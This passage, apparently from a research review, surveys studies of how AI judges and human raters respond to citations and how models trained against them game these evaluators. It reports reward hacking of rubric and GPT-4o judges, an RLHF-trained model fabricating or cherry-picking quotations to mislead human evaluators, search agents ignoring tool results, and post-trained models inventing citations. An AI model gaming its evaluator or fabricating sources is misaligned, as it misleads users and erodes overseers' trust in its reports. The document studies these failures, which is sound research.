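| Evaluator | Diversity of sources | Number of citations | Length | Unique content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 | −1.2 (n.s.) | +4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 | +11.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | +1.4 (n.s.) | +11.1 | +13.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | −0.4 (n.s.) | +9.4 | +18.0 |
| Skywork Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 | 0.0 (n.s.) | +9.2 |

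All four judges favoured diverse sources more than the researchers did, although they could not assess the quality of those sources. They differed widely in how they scored the number of citations. Optimising an agent against Skywork on questions like these would reward it for citing less often, while optimising it against Gemma would not clearly reward any change. Skywork's penalty of 12.8 points may be specific to the data, because none of the four judges significantly penalised higher citation counts on ResearchQA.

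None of the judges significantly penalised mismatched citations on ResearchQA either, even though the annotators did. A judge can find a mismatch without opening any source, by comparing the citation numbers in the text with the reference list. Access to the sources would therefore not have been enough for these judges, because they also needed to make that comparison.

Hou and colleagues then picked one answer at random from each ResearchQA pair and corrupted its references in one of four ways, leaving its text unchanged. Replacing the years with future ones, replacing them with random wrong years in the past, or shuffling the words in the titles made the judges 5.9 to 20.1 points less likely to choose the answer. Swapping the web addresses among the references, so that each title had the wrong link, reduced that likelihood by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the reduction was significant for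 just two judges.

The judges therefore responded to the references, but they don't seem to have checked them. Swapping the links mattered least, even though a reader who clicked one would land on the wrong paper. All four judges also reacted more strongly to random past years than to future ones, even though a future publication date is impossible, possibly because a random past year often makes a source look old. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judges favoured answers labelled as coming from 2025 over those labelled 1950. However, the age of the cited papers had no significant effect on any judge in the SciArena data.

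### Adding citations to an unchanged answer

Regressions can't fully separate the effect of citations from that of the answers that contain them. An early comparison of links had the same problem, because the preferred and rejected answers also differed in many other ways. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) counted how often each group contained links. When GPT-4 was the judge on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, 0.42% of preferred answers had a link, against 0.20% of rejected ones. Human voters on Chatbot Arena, Search Arena's parent site, showed no such preference, with 0.11% and 0.13%. But only about 60 answers on each side of the human comparison had links, so it can't rule out a modest preference.

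In one AlpacaEval pair, the user asked for sentences that contained a particular phrase and came from sources such as *The Guardian* or *Forbes*. GPT-4 preferred an answer that supplied two sentences attributed to those publications over one that declined to quote them. A judge could prefer the first answer because it names its sources or because it attempts the task.

In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) avoided this problem by adding citations to answers without changing their substance. They started from 200 questions in HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, and 200 in FinQA, which covers financial calculations. For each question they made a plain answer and a version with additions such as source titles, citation markers and retrieved snippets. The additions contained no new facts relevant to the question, so a judge scoring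 only substance should have called a tie.

When asked only which HotpotQA answer was better overall, GPT-5.5 chose the cited version 85.8% of the time and almost never chose the plain one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the cited version 50.9% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%, and both called a tie in nearly all other cases. The FinQA results were similar. Zhao and colleagues also tested 1,000 more natural HotpotQA pairs with matching final answers but different sourcing. GPT-5.5 chose the answer that looked better cited 93.5% of the time, compared with 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 24.6% for DeepSeek V4-Flash. Two annotators checked 200 of these pairs, and both rated the answers as equivalent in 183.

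The researchers added one element at a time to the plain answer to find out what the judges were responding to. The table shows how often each judge chose the altered answer minus how often it chose the plain one, in percentage points.

| Addition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full citations | +74.2 | +51.5 | +46.8 |
| Source names only | +58.8 | +28.2 | +9.5 |
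| Empty citation formatting | −48.0 | −2.0 | +11.8 |
| Evidence text only | −83.8 | −1.2 | −16.5 |
| Sentence numbers only | −4.5 | 0.0 | +0.8 |
| Extra length only | −99.5 | −99.8 | −92.2 |

Length doesn't explain the preference, since all three judges rejected answers that added only extra text. This is consistent with Llama, Gemma and Qwen preferring long answers on SciArena, where a longer answer could contain more information. Source names explained much of the preference. GPT-5.5 strongly preferred an answer that named its sources, but it marked down an answer that included the evidence without saying where it came from.

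Judges that chose the cited answer almost always mentioned sources or citations in their written explanations, often describing the answer as better supported or easier to verify. However, *The Judge Who Never Admits* found that judges rarely mentioned the date labels that shifted their verdicts. They also favoured answers labelled as written by an expert, then those labelled as written by a person, then those labelled as written by a language model.

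Preferring the cited version can be reasonable, since the judges were asked which answer was better overall and an answer that names its sources is easier for a reader to check. The preference becomes a problem when it outweighs a real difference in quality. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but the cited one left out or weakened a necessary step in the supporting evidence. Both annotators preferred the plain answer in 91 pairs. Given the same simple instruction, all three judges chose the plain answer at least 99.5% of the time.

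Results changed in another 100 pairs, where the plain answer was only slightly more specific and the annotators mostly called a tie. GPT-5.5 chose the cited but slightly vaguer answer 50.5% of the time, DeepSeek 24.5% and Claude 10.0%. Citations seem to work mainly as a tie-breaker for these judges, at least when the flaw in the cited answer is visible in the text.

A preference that only breaks ties can still have a large effect under best-of-n, because many samples from one model are about equally good. Suppose one answer in ten names extra sources and is otherwise no better than the rest. If the judge always picks such an answer when there is one, best-of-16 returns one 81% of the time.

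It is less clear whether citations can make a judge accept a wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues gave the cited version a wrong final answer in some pairs and report that the judges picked the correct answer at least 93% of the time. But their detailed figures come from a procedure that removes the citations before the judge compares the answers. These figures therefore show that judges can recognise the errors without the citations, but not that they would still reject the wrong answer if they saw the citations.

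The judges' preference for citations also depends on their instructions. When Zhao and colleagues told the judges to call a tie whenever two answers were equally correct, the preference disappeared in equivalent pairs. But the judges then also called ties when one answer was better supported. GPT-5.5 chose the answer with complete evidence only 2% of the time, down from 100%. A milder instruction to put correctness first and use completeness of support as the tie-breaker left GPT-5.5 at 99% but reduced Claude to 71.5% and DeepSeek to 79%.

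Other recent tests look at how judges react to citations when the cited answer is worse. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) defines authority bias as preferring answers with citations or authoritative references regardless of whether they are correct, and builds its tests from pairs that people have already ranked. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) has a language model add one or two invented studies to a wrong answer and rewrite the correct answer in a casual or hesitant style. This is a demanding test, but a judge that picks the wrong answer may be responding to either the invented studies or the correct answer's style.

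### Which sentences people want cited

Raters may also care about which sentences have a citation. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) asked 402 people to compare pairs of Wikipedia sentences and choose which one in each pair should have a citation. The sentences came from eight categories based on the labels that Wikipedia's editors attach to problem passages, such as vague wording or doubtful claims. After removing broken sentences, the researchers had 2,596 pairs, each judged by one person.

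People wanted citations for medical claims more than for any other category. They chose the medical sentence over a vague one 75.9% of the time and over one full of jargon 57.3%. They also chose sentences with numbers 61.9% of the time.

Ando and Harada then asked 11 language models to make the same choices. The best, a DeepSeek model, agreed with people 62.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This may be closer to the achievable maximum than it sounds. Nobody measured how often two people would agree on these pairs, but WebGPT's raters agreed with each other only 73% of the time when comparing whole answers.

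Most models chose sentences that Wikipedia's editors had marked "citation needed" more often than people did. Llama 70B chose them 74.8% of the time, compared with 58.7% for people. All the models chose sentences with numbers less often than people did, although GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 came close to the human rate. Ando and Harada attribute the models' stronger preference for "citation needed" sentences to Wikipedia text in the training data. They didn't test this by changing the data, but the preference is plausibly a citation habit that doesn't come from training for raters' approval.

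If raters notice missing citations mainly on medical claims and numbers, an agent could win their approval by citing sources for them, whether or not the sources support what it says. The study can't show whether this would work, because participants saw only the sentences, with no citations to judge.

### What preference data cannot show

Knowing what evaluators prefer doesn't show that a model trained on their verdicts would exploit those preferences. The votes cover only answers that existing models had written. Search Arena's answers averaged about 6 citations for most kinds of request, so its coefficient is weak evidence of how users would react to 40. Training could also improve the answers in other ways that win more votes, leaving little to gain from padding them with citations.

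These data are correlational, but as Hou and colleagues point out, a judge can learn to rely on a feature that doesn't cause people's preferences. If thorough answers tend to have more citations, a reward model could learn to reward citations, as can happen with length, even if people care only about thoroughness.

Comparing released models doesn't settle this either. Miroyan and colleagues found that one of Perplexity's reasoning models cited more blogs and community sites, and fewer Wikipedia articles, than a non-reasoning version with the same search module. This matches what users in their study liked. Training on similar preferences could have produced the difference, but so could better judgement about which pages answered the question.

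Ando and Harada then trained five models directly on part of their preference data. Agreement with people on held-out pairs rose by 9% to 12% in relative terms for two small Llama models and Mistral Large, and fell slightly for Llama 70B and Mistral Small. So at least some models can learn people's citation preferences from comparisons. However, the models in this test only chose between two sentences. They did not search for sources and write an answer to be scored.

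## What happens when models are optimised against an evaluator

To find out whether optimisation makes answers worse, researchers have to score them against a measure the model wasn't optimised for, such as an answer key. If the proxy reward rises and the independent score doesn't, the model has probably exploited its evaluator. The experiments that measured this gap most directly did not involve browsing, so they are evidence about browsing agents only by analogy. In one, a model quoted from a passage that human evaluators could read, and in the others models answered without looking anything up.

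### WebGPT: higher approval and no collapse

WebGPT browsed the web, and optimisation made raters like its answers more. They preferred the largest model with best-of-64 to the plain imitation model 68% of the time, and the version trained with reinforcement learning to the imitation model 58% of the time. Combining the two methods was hardly better than using best-of-n alone. Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that most of the reward model's training comparisons involved answers from imitation models or best-of-n, which may have made the reward model easier for reinforcement learning to exploit.

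Both figures measure the raters' approval, which the reward model is trained to predict, so neither tests accuracy. They were also unlikely to reveal a collapse in approval. Best-of-64 is light optimisation, and OpenAI used human evaluations to compare a couple of stopping points for the largest reinforcement-learning run, so it would probably have noticed a version that raters disliked.

TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, provided a more independent measure. With best-of-64, 75% of the largest model's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative ("I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative). All three WebGPT models did better than all the GPT-3 models they came from. But GPT-3 had no browser, and Nakano and colleagues did not run the imitation model on TruthfulQA, so the result can't show whether best-of-64 made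 WebGPT more or less truthful.

WebGPT could answer only after saving at least one real quotation, but a quarter of its answers were still false. GopherCite's software verified its quotations, but a verified quotation could also support a false answer.

The signs of cherry-picking were slight. Besides the small question-stance test, the researchers collected 64 answers to the question "What does a wedding look like?" Twenty contained the word "America" or "American", and only four focused on another named culture. These answers came from the imitation model, so optimisation against the reward model did not cause the bias. Choosing the answer with the highest reward-model score would not have removed it either, because that answer's only mention of variety was that there is no typical *American* wedding.

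### When approval rises and correctness does not

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared human approval with an answer key. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the kind of training WebGPT's developers used. The main task came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with passages of about 5,000 tokens. The researchers reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose one and argue for it, often quoting the passage.

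Wen and colleagues used Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta. They first trained it to imitate existing answers and arguments, then applied reinforcement learning with one of two reward models. The general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons by Chatbot Arena users, and the task-specific one learned from people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions.

Wen and colleagues then hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge 250 questions. Each evaluator had the passage and three minutes to decide which option was right, and did not know whether the argument came from the model before or after reinforcement learning. After training with the general reward model, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points, but correctness hardly changed and stayed close to the 50% that guessing would give.

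The researchers ran a similar experiment on programming. The reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests for a problem, and the independent measure was whether it passed all the tests, which averaged 34 per problem. The table shows the human results for all three rewards.

| Training reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All judgements that were wrong, before → after |
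|---|---|---|---|
| General reward model (reading) | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Task-specific reward model (reading) | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Two simplest tests (programming) | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The figures for wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. With the general reward model, 76% of the evaluators made more mistakes on the trained model's answers, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain it either. The evaluators also used the full three minutes for the model's answers from both before and after training.

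The programming results show how a model can learn to pass an evaluator's particular checks. Evaluators usually wrote three to five simple tests, which the model had never seen. In one example, the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test, so the less accurate program looked better to the evaluator. The trained model's incorrect programs were also more complex and had fewer helper functions, which made their errors harder to find by reading the code.

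### How the wrong answers used evidence

The reading model invented quotations both before and after reinforcement learning, but evaluators found the trained model's inventions more convincing. The earlier model's were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. The trained model defended an answer about open-access journals with economic statistics that it attributed to named researchers. Wen and colleagues classify this evidence as fabricated, but an evaluator accepted the answer because of the statistics.

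The model also quoted real text selectively. One question was what the Belphins, the rulers of Earth in a science-fiction story, really are. The correct answer was robots, but both versions of the model argued that they were aliens. Evaluators objected that the earlier model's quotation did not rule out robots. The trained model quoted a line about coming from beyond the stars, and an evaluator wrote that the model had provided the evidence needed. The quotation was in the passage, so searching for it would not have exposed the error.

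These are selected examples. Wen and colleagues don't report how often each tactic appeared before and after training, so the examples can't show that training made cherry-picking more frequent. Some of the change was better writing. The earlier model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, and the trained model contradicted itself less.

The researchers also trained a model with the answer key as its reward, which comes close to the controlled test that Naboulsi asked for. On 160 of the questions, correctness rose, and false acceptances rose much less than with the imperfect rewards, which supports the idea that the choice of reward mattered. But on the reading task, the answer key did not reward better arguments, and evaluators often found the model's arguments so unconvincing that they marked themselves unsure. Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" as not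 approving, so poor arguments alone would have kept false acceptances low.

### Faults in the training set-up

Other researchers trying to build on this experiment found serious problems in its code. During reinforcement learning, the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, which made most questions impossible to answer. The reward models received the question, the options and the argument but not the story, so they had no way to distinguish real quotations from invented ones.

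The model could therefore do little better than guess, and it could reliably raise its score only by arguing more persuasively. When the critics reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, in about 98% of its answers. The published checkpoint from before reinforcement learning already chose B 88.5% of the time.

The critics then ran a corrected version with the general reward model. They switched to a model that could read the whole story and had it write its argument before choosing an option. They also gave the reward model the story and indicated in its prompts which quotations matched the story word for word. This time reward and accuracy rose together, accuracy from 49% to 72%.

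This rerun is strong evidence that the original result depends on its set-up, but it doesn't show which fault was responsible. When the critics kept the new model but again cut the stories short and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy was much lower than in the corrected run and still did not fall as the reward rose. The change of model or the order of argument and choice must therefore account for part of the difference. The critics did not repeat the human evaluations and corrected only one of the three experiments. In the programming experiment, the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, a milder version of the same fault.

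The original team replied that they had deliberately withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. They also argued that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that smaller companies may not be able to afford anything else. The critics answered that the paper mentions neither choice and presents its training as standard practice. They added that the human judges in the earlier work the team based its design on had other help, such as marks showing which quotations were genuine.

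This criticism doesn't invalidate the human measurements. People accepted far more wrong answers from the model after it was trained, and nobody has found a fault in how Wen and colleagues measured that. But the claim that ordinary training on human feedback produces this effect no longer holds, at least for the reading task. The experiment instead shows what can happen when a model that usually can't know the answer learns from an evaluator that can't check it.

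Browsing agents can get into a similar position. An agent normally has access to the pages it found, so the shortened stories are most like a failed search. Evaluators without access to the sources are much more common. WebGPT's reward model received only the quotes the agent had saved, and the judges that Hou and colleagues tested could not open any sources.

### When a judge credits what is not there

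Rubrics should make it harder for a model to win with a persuasive argument, because the judge has to check specific points. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical and scientific questions. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge. Every 25 training steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 used the same rubrics to mark the model's answers to a fixed set of test questions. The model did not browse, and the judges worked from the rubric without searching for sources.

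The researchers looked at criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit, and measured what share of them the panel rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits rejected by the whole panel}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

Suppose the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight, and all three panel members reject the same four. The exploitation rate is then 40%. A criterion doesn't count as exploited if even one panel member accepts it, so the measure is conservative.

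| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the proxy reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Repeating the medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters gave about the same rise in exploitation. Some of that rise could be noise, because once a model stops improving, the judge's random errors may make up more of the new credits. But random errors would not explain why the proxy reward kept rising.

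On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained against GPT-4o-mini also showed a real decline. Its score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. This rise and fall resembles the overoptimisation curves from Gao and colleagues' experiments. The model trained against GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at its last checkpoint.

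Mahmoud and colleagues classified all 53,447 wrong credits with the help of GPT-5.4. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer only implied or left out. In the remaining 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea or an answer that was merely on the right topic.

A judge of research reports could make the same mistakes. Suppose a criterion requires a report to name a drug trial, give its size and explain why it may not apply to children. The judge might give full credit to a report that only names the trial, treat the warning about children as implied, or accept a different trial of the same drug. Each kind of error made up about the same share of the total for both judges, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors. A stronger judge would therefore probably make these errors less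 often, but could still make any of them.

### Answers that meet the rubric and get worse

A judge can also apply the rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original medical model with the version trained against GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when judging by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it.

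The judges who worked without the rubric rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The answers had become much longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones.

The rubrics probably encouraged this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting, made up 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that checked whether claims were correct or whether something undesirable was absent. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this link as correlational because they did not retrain the model with differently weighted rubrics.

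The conflicting verdicts don't prove that the original answers were better in every respect. The judges may just have disliked the extra length, as the judges in Zhao and colleagues' tests rejected answers that added only length. The lower rating for factual correctness is more worrying, but it came from language models, not doctors. Each configuration was also trained only once, so some of the differences between runs could be due to chance.

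The same imbalance could reward a browsing agent for citing more sources and reporting more findings, with little penalty for errors. A rubric could counter cherry-picking by requiring the report to mention the contrary evidence, but whoever writes the rubric has to find that evidence first.

### A format that made wrong answers pass

In the experiments above, the judge had no reference answer to compare with. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a judge that had one and still accepted wrong answers. Su compared four reward mixtures on each of four models, for a total of 16 runs. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA questions, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched the correct one. The model did not search the web or cite sources.

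After about 400 training steps, the share of answers that GPT-4o marked correct on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions kept out of training, jumped from about 5% to about 95%. At the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of answers correct on a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions. Only 6.7% of all the answers in this sample contained the reference answer or its main words, compared with 8.0% before training. Of the roughly 47 answers that GPT-4o marked correct, about 7 did, so about 85% were wrong by this test. On HotpotQA itself, GPT-4o marked 50.7% of answers correct, and 16.0% of answers contained the reference.

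The word match is crude, since it can miss a correct answer phrased differently and credit a wrong one that mentions the right name. But the original model's scores by the two methods were close, at 5.3% and 8.0%, so crude matching is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The judge was also consistent, marking 32% to 34% of the same SimpleQA answers correct across five repeat gradings.

After training, the model wrote longer answers with headings, bold text and bullet points. On HotpotQA, 55% of its answers had an invented "Key context" section, compared with at most 13% in any other run. Of these features, the "Key context" section most resembles good sourcing, because it surrounds a wrong answer with what looks like background evidence.

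Su then had GPT-4o add this kind of formatting to other models' answers without changing their content. The untrained model's score on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, which suggests that GPT-4o responds to formatting in general. However, Su gives no word-match results for the rewritten answers, so GPT-4o may have added correct information while reformatting them. Su also argues that reformatting barely helped the model that had exploited the judge, because that model already used the format the judge scored highly. Its gain was small on three of the four tests, but on the fourth its score rose by 10 points.

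Reward hacking appeared in one of the 16 runs. Su later switched to a much shorter grading prompt with no randomness in the judge's output, and did not see the problem again in many further runs. That doesn't prove the new prompt solved it, since the problem was rare to begin with and the later runs also used different models and data.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models this kind of failure by splitting a judge's score $J$ into three parts:

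$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the average of $B$ instead of the average of $r_{\text{true}}$. In Su's run, the judge's bias toward structured answers seems to have been a large part of $B$.

Answers that exploit an evaluator need not look unusual. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and found that language models grading the solutions without worked examples were easy to exploit. The answers that fooled the graders were ordinary wrong solutions, so checking for strange formatting would not have caught them.

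### Training runs with search agents

Most published reinforcement learning for search agents uses questions with short, known answers. According to *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), rewarding only the final answer lets an agent take shortcuts and make false statements along the way without penalty. An agent that guesses correctly gets the same reward as one that finds the evidence.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, call one such shortcut tool-call hacking. They describe a typical reward as

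$$R = \lambda R_{\text{format}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{answer}}$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ rewards correctly written tool calls, $R_{\text{answer}}$ rewards the right answer, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Suppose a model already knows the capital of Australia. It can run a search, ignore the results, answer "Canberra" and collect the full reward. The answer is correct, but the search contributed nothing to it. If the model learns this habit and applies it to questions where its memory is wrong, its answers will look researched without being accurate.

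Ma and colleagues report two symptoms. Agents rely on a narrow set of tools, and their reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. To test for the second, a researcher can change the search results in a way that ought to matter and see whether the answer changes. For the first, Ma and colleagues tracked how evenly an agent used its $K$ tools:

$$\tilde{H} = -\frac{\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log K}$$

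where $p_i$ is the share of calls that go to tool $i$. With four tools, equal use gives a value of 1, and sending 97% of calls to one tool and 1% to each of the others gives about 0.12. The value fell during the training of DeepResearcher, an open agent that learned on the live web. On its own this is weak evidence of reward hacking, because an agent that discovers which tool works best will also use it more.

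A reward for citations can be gamed in other ways. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses a judge to score whether an agent's cited documents contain every step needed to reach the answer. An agent could get the best possible score by citing everything it retrieved, which the paper calls "citation hacking", so the judge also penalises irrelevant citations. This penalty is a precaution, as are the rubric items that Shao and colleagues can use to penalise verbatim copying. These precautions show that researchers take gamed citation scores seriously, but not that an agent had learned to game them, so they are much weaker evidence than a measured gap.

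*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) comes closer to measuring how training affects citations. It tests whether search agents trained with reinforcement learning cite passages they actually used, or settle on a claim first and then attach a passage that fits. It does this by planting the words of a claim in another passage and checking whether the model cites that passage. The paper concludes that accurate answers don't guarantee faithful citations.

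The comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the agents, unlike the baseline, had also been fine-tuned and had trained on search data. That would take another model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning. The agents also had to answer from five fixed passages, although they had trained to run their own searches. Citing the doctored passage may not be a fault, since the altered text does contain the claim.

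*DR Tulu* is a counterexample, because optimising the agent against a judge improved its scores on tests outside its training. Shao and colleagues first trained the agent to imitate research by GPT-5, then applied reinforcement learning with GPT-4.1-mini as judge. Its average score on four research benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 65.6. The largest gain, from 72.3 to 88.3, was on a test of scientific reports that also measures citation precision and recall.

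These gains make a general collapse in quality unlikely, but all four benchmarks use rubrics to grade answers and could share the weaknesses of the training reward. On one of them, HealthBench, *DR Tulu*'s score rose from 38.1 to 52.8. The HealthBench score also kept rising in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the stronger judge, but judges without a rubric preferred the answers the model gave before training.

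## Whether post-trained models invent more citations than base models

Developers of some open models publish a copy from each stage of training, so researchers can compare a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with the same model after post-training. Naboulsi used such copies to test whether fabricated citations are a form of reward hacking. The models had no search tool and answered from memory, so the study is about a habit that a browsing agent could inherit. Naboulsi registered the predictions and statistical tests before querying any model.

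### How the study worked

The 900 questions cover US federal case law, medicine and other scientific literature, with 300 in each domain. A third ask for well-known works, such as scientific papers with at least 1,000 citations. Another third ask for real but obscure works, with 2 to 49 citations. The rest ask for works that don't exist, which Naboulsi made up and checked against four databases to make sure they didn't resemble real ones.

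The obscure works were meant to separate inability from incentive, since a model is unlikely to recall them but could easily believe there is something to cite. Naboulsi thought the incentive to fabricate was strongest for these works and predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most there.

The main analysis used twelve models from three families, all developed by the Allen Institute for AI from 2024 base models. Two of the families are Tülu 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the third is OLMo 2, with 13 billion. Each family has a base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning, a version after preference optimisation and a final release. Every model answered every question under four prompts. The first was the question alone, and the second asked for at least two academic citations. The third told the model that admitting uncertainty was better than giving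 a wrong citation. The fourth asked for at least three substantial paragraphs and did not mention sources.

This produced 43,200 answers. A program looked up their citations in bibliographic and legal databases, and a judge with web search then checked the ones it couldn't confirm. An answer counted as fabricated if any of its citations was invented, and as honest if it cited nothing.

### Fabrication at each stage of training

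For obscure works, the estimated chance of a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final releases. The table gives the raw rates for all questions and prompts together.

| Model family | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 9.4% | 35.6% | 51.1% | 52.8% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 9.0% | 28.5% | 40.7% | 40.7% |
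| OLMo 2 13B | 3.3% | 34.1% | 49.4% | 48.9% |

In each model family, at least 60% of the rise in invented citations came with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers without scoring the model's own. Most of the rest came with preference optimisation, which uses judgements of which answer is better. Evaluators' preferences could therefore have directly caused only the smaller part of the rise. They could also have contributed indirectly, if the developers chose example answers that looked well sourced.

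Base models also rarely cite anything. Only 5.3% of the OLMo base model's answers contained a citation, compared with 76.3% for the final release. Dividing the fabrication rate by the citing rate roughly estimates how often an answer with citations included an invented one. For Tülu 70B this share was about 48% before and after post-training, and for OLMo it was a little over 60% both times. Only Tülu 8B got clearly worse, going from about 44% to 66%. The comparison is rough because base and post-trained models cited sources on different questions. Still, it suggests that post-training mostly made these models cite more often, and that their citations were unreliable from the start.

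### The prediction that failed

With each stage of training, the odds of fabrication rose by a factor of 2.41 for well-known works. For obscure works, that factor was multiplied by a further 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21), but the difference is not statistically significant. Naboulsi reports this as a null result and says it did not support the main prediction that fabrication would rise most for obscure works.

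The twelve-model study could easily have missed a real effect, because it had a 73% chance of detecting one of the predicted size, below its own 80% minimum. Naboulsi had planned to use 23 models but ran only twelve, and noticed this after seeing the null result. Naboulsi then added three models from the original list, under a rule that fixed the selection before those models generated any answers. This raised the chance of detection to 83%, or 69% under the stricter threshold that allows for multiple tests. The extra factor for obscure works was now 0.93 (0.86 to 1.01), slightly in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Low power is therefore no longer a good explanation for the failed prediction.

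This result is evidence against the idea that models learn to fabricate citations selectively, where the incentive is greatest. It is weaker evidence against reward hacking in general. An evaluator who never looks up references would reward invented ones equally in all three groups, so training on that evaluator's ratings could increase fabrication in every group. A habit copied from example answers could have the same effect. Because the predicted pattern did not appear, the results for obscure works can't show whether incentives or something else caused the increase.

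### Asking for citations

The clearest result comes from changing the prompt while leaving the model alone. In the twelve-model analysis, asking for citations raised the estimated fabrication rate of post-trained models from 34.2% to 73.7%. In base models the rate fell from 9.0% to 0.8%. The difference between the two changes is

$$(73.7 - 34.2) - (0.8 - 9.0) \approx 47.8 \text{ percentage points (from unrounded rates)}$$

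When asked for citations, the base models mostly stopped citing anything, so their fall doesn't mean that they became more careful, and part of the 47.8-point difference reflects their failure to follow the instruction. With fifteen models, the difference was 41.5 points, and the rise among post-trained models hardly changed. The new Qwen2.5-72B base model behaved like a post-trained one, with its raw rate rising from 47.8% to 71.7%, and Naboulsi doesn't know why.

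Asking for citations could increase fabrication simply by making answers longer, so the control prompt asked for several paragraphs. After a correction to the planned analysis, post-trained models fabricated 28.4 points more often when asked for citations than when asked for length. The original plan accepted every citation that the databases had confirmed, but Naboulsi checked 20 of these by hand and found that eight were fabricated. The judge then re-examined 6,852 of the confirmed citations. Without this correction the gap is 12.6 points, so the request for citations matters either way, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how well the citations are checked.

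Asking for citations increased fabrication most where a model was most likely to know a correct answer. With all twelve models pooled, fabrication rose from 16% to 45% for well-known works, from 29% to 51% for obscure ones and from 55% to 61% for non-existent ones. This may be because the prompt required at least two citations, so a model that knew the right work still had to find another. For non-existent works, asking for a long answer led to even more fabrication (68%) than asking for citations.

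Part of the effect also comes from the scoring. A single invented citation counts against an answer, so a model that gives more citations has more chances to fail. In the fifteen-model analysis, asking for citations multiplied the odds of fabrication by a factor 6.75 times as large in post-trained models as in base models. Adjusting for the number of citations reduced this ratio to 2.28.

### What a simple evaluator would reward

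Naboulsi also built a preference model whose only inputs are the number of citations, their formatting, and how plausible their authors and publications look. It does not check whether a citation exists. After training on Tülu answers, it scored the final OLMo release above the OLMo base model in 86% of pairs.

This preference comes almost entirely from the number of citations. In the 904 pairs where both answers had the same number, the model's preference for the final release fell to 51.6%, and 856 of those pairs were ties. Plausible authors and journals therefore added very little to the preference. An evaluator that rewards citations without checking them would favour the models that fabricate more, but Naboulsi did not test the evaluators that trained Tülu or OLMo. Real evaluators may also behave differently. Members of the public tended to vote for answers with more citations, while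 researchers penalised extra citations when the range of sources stayed the same.

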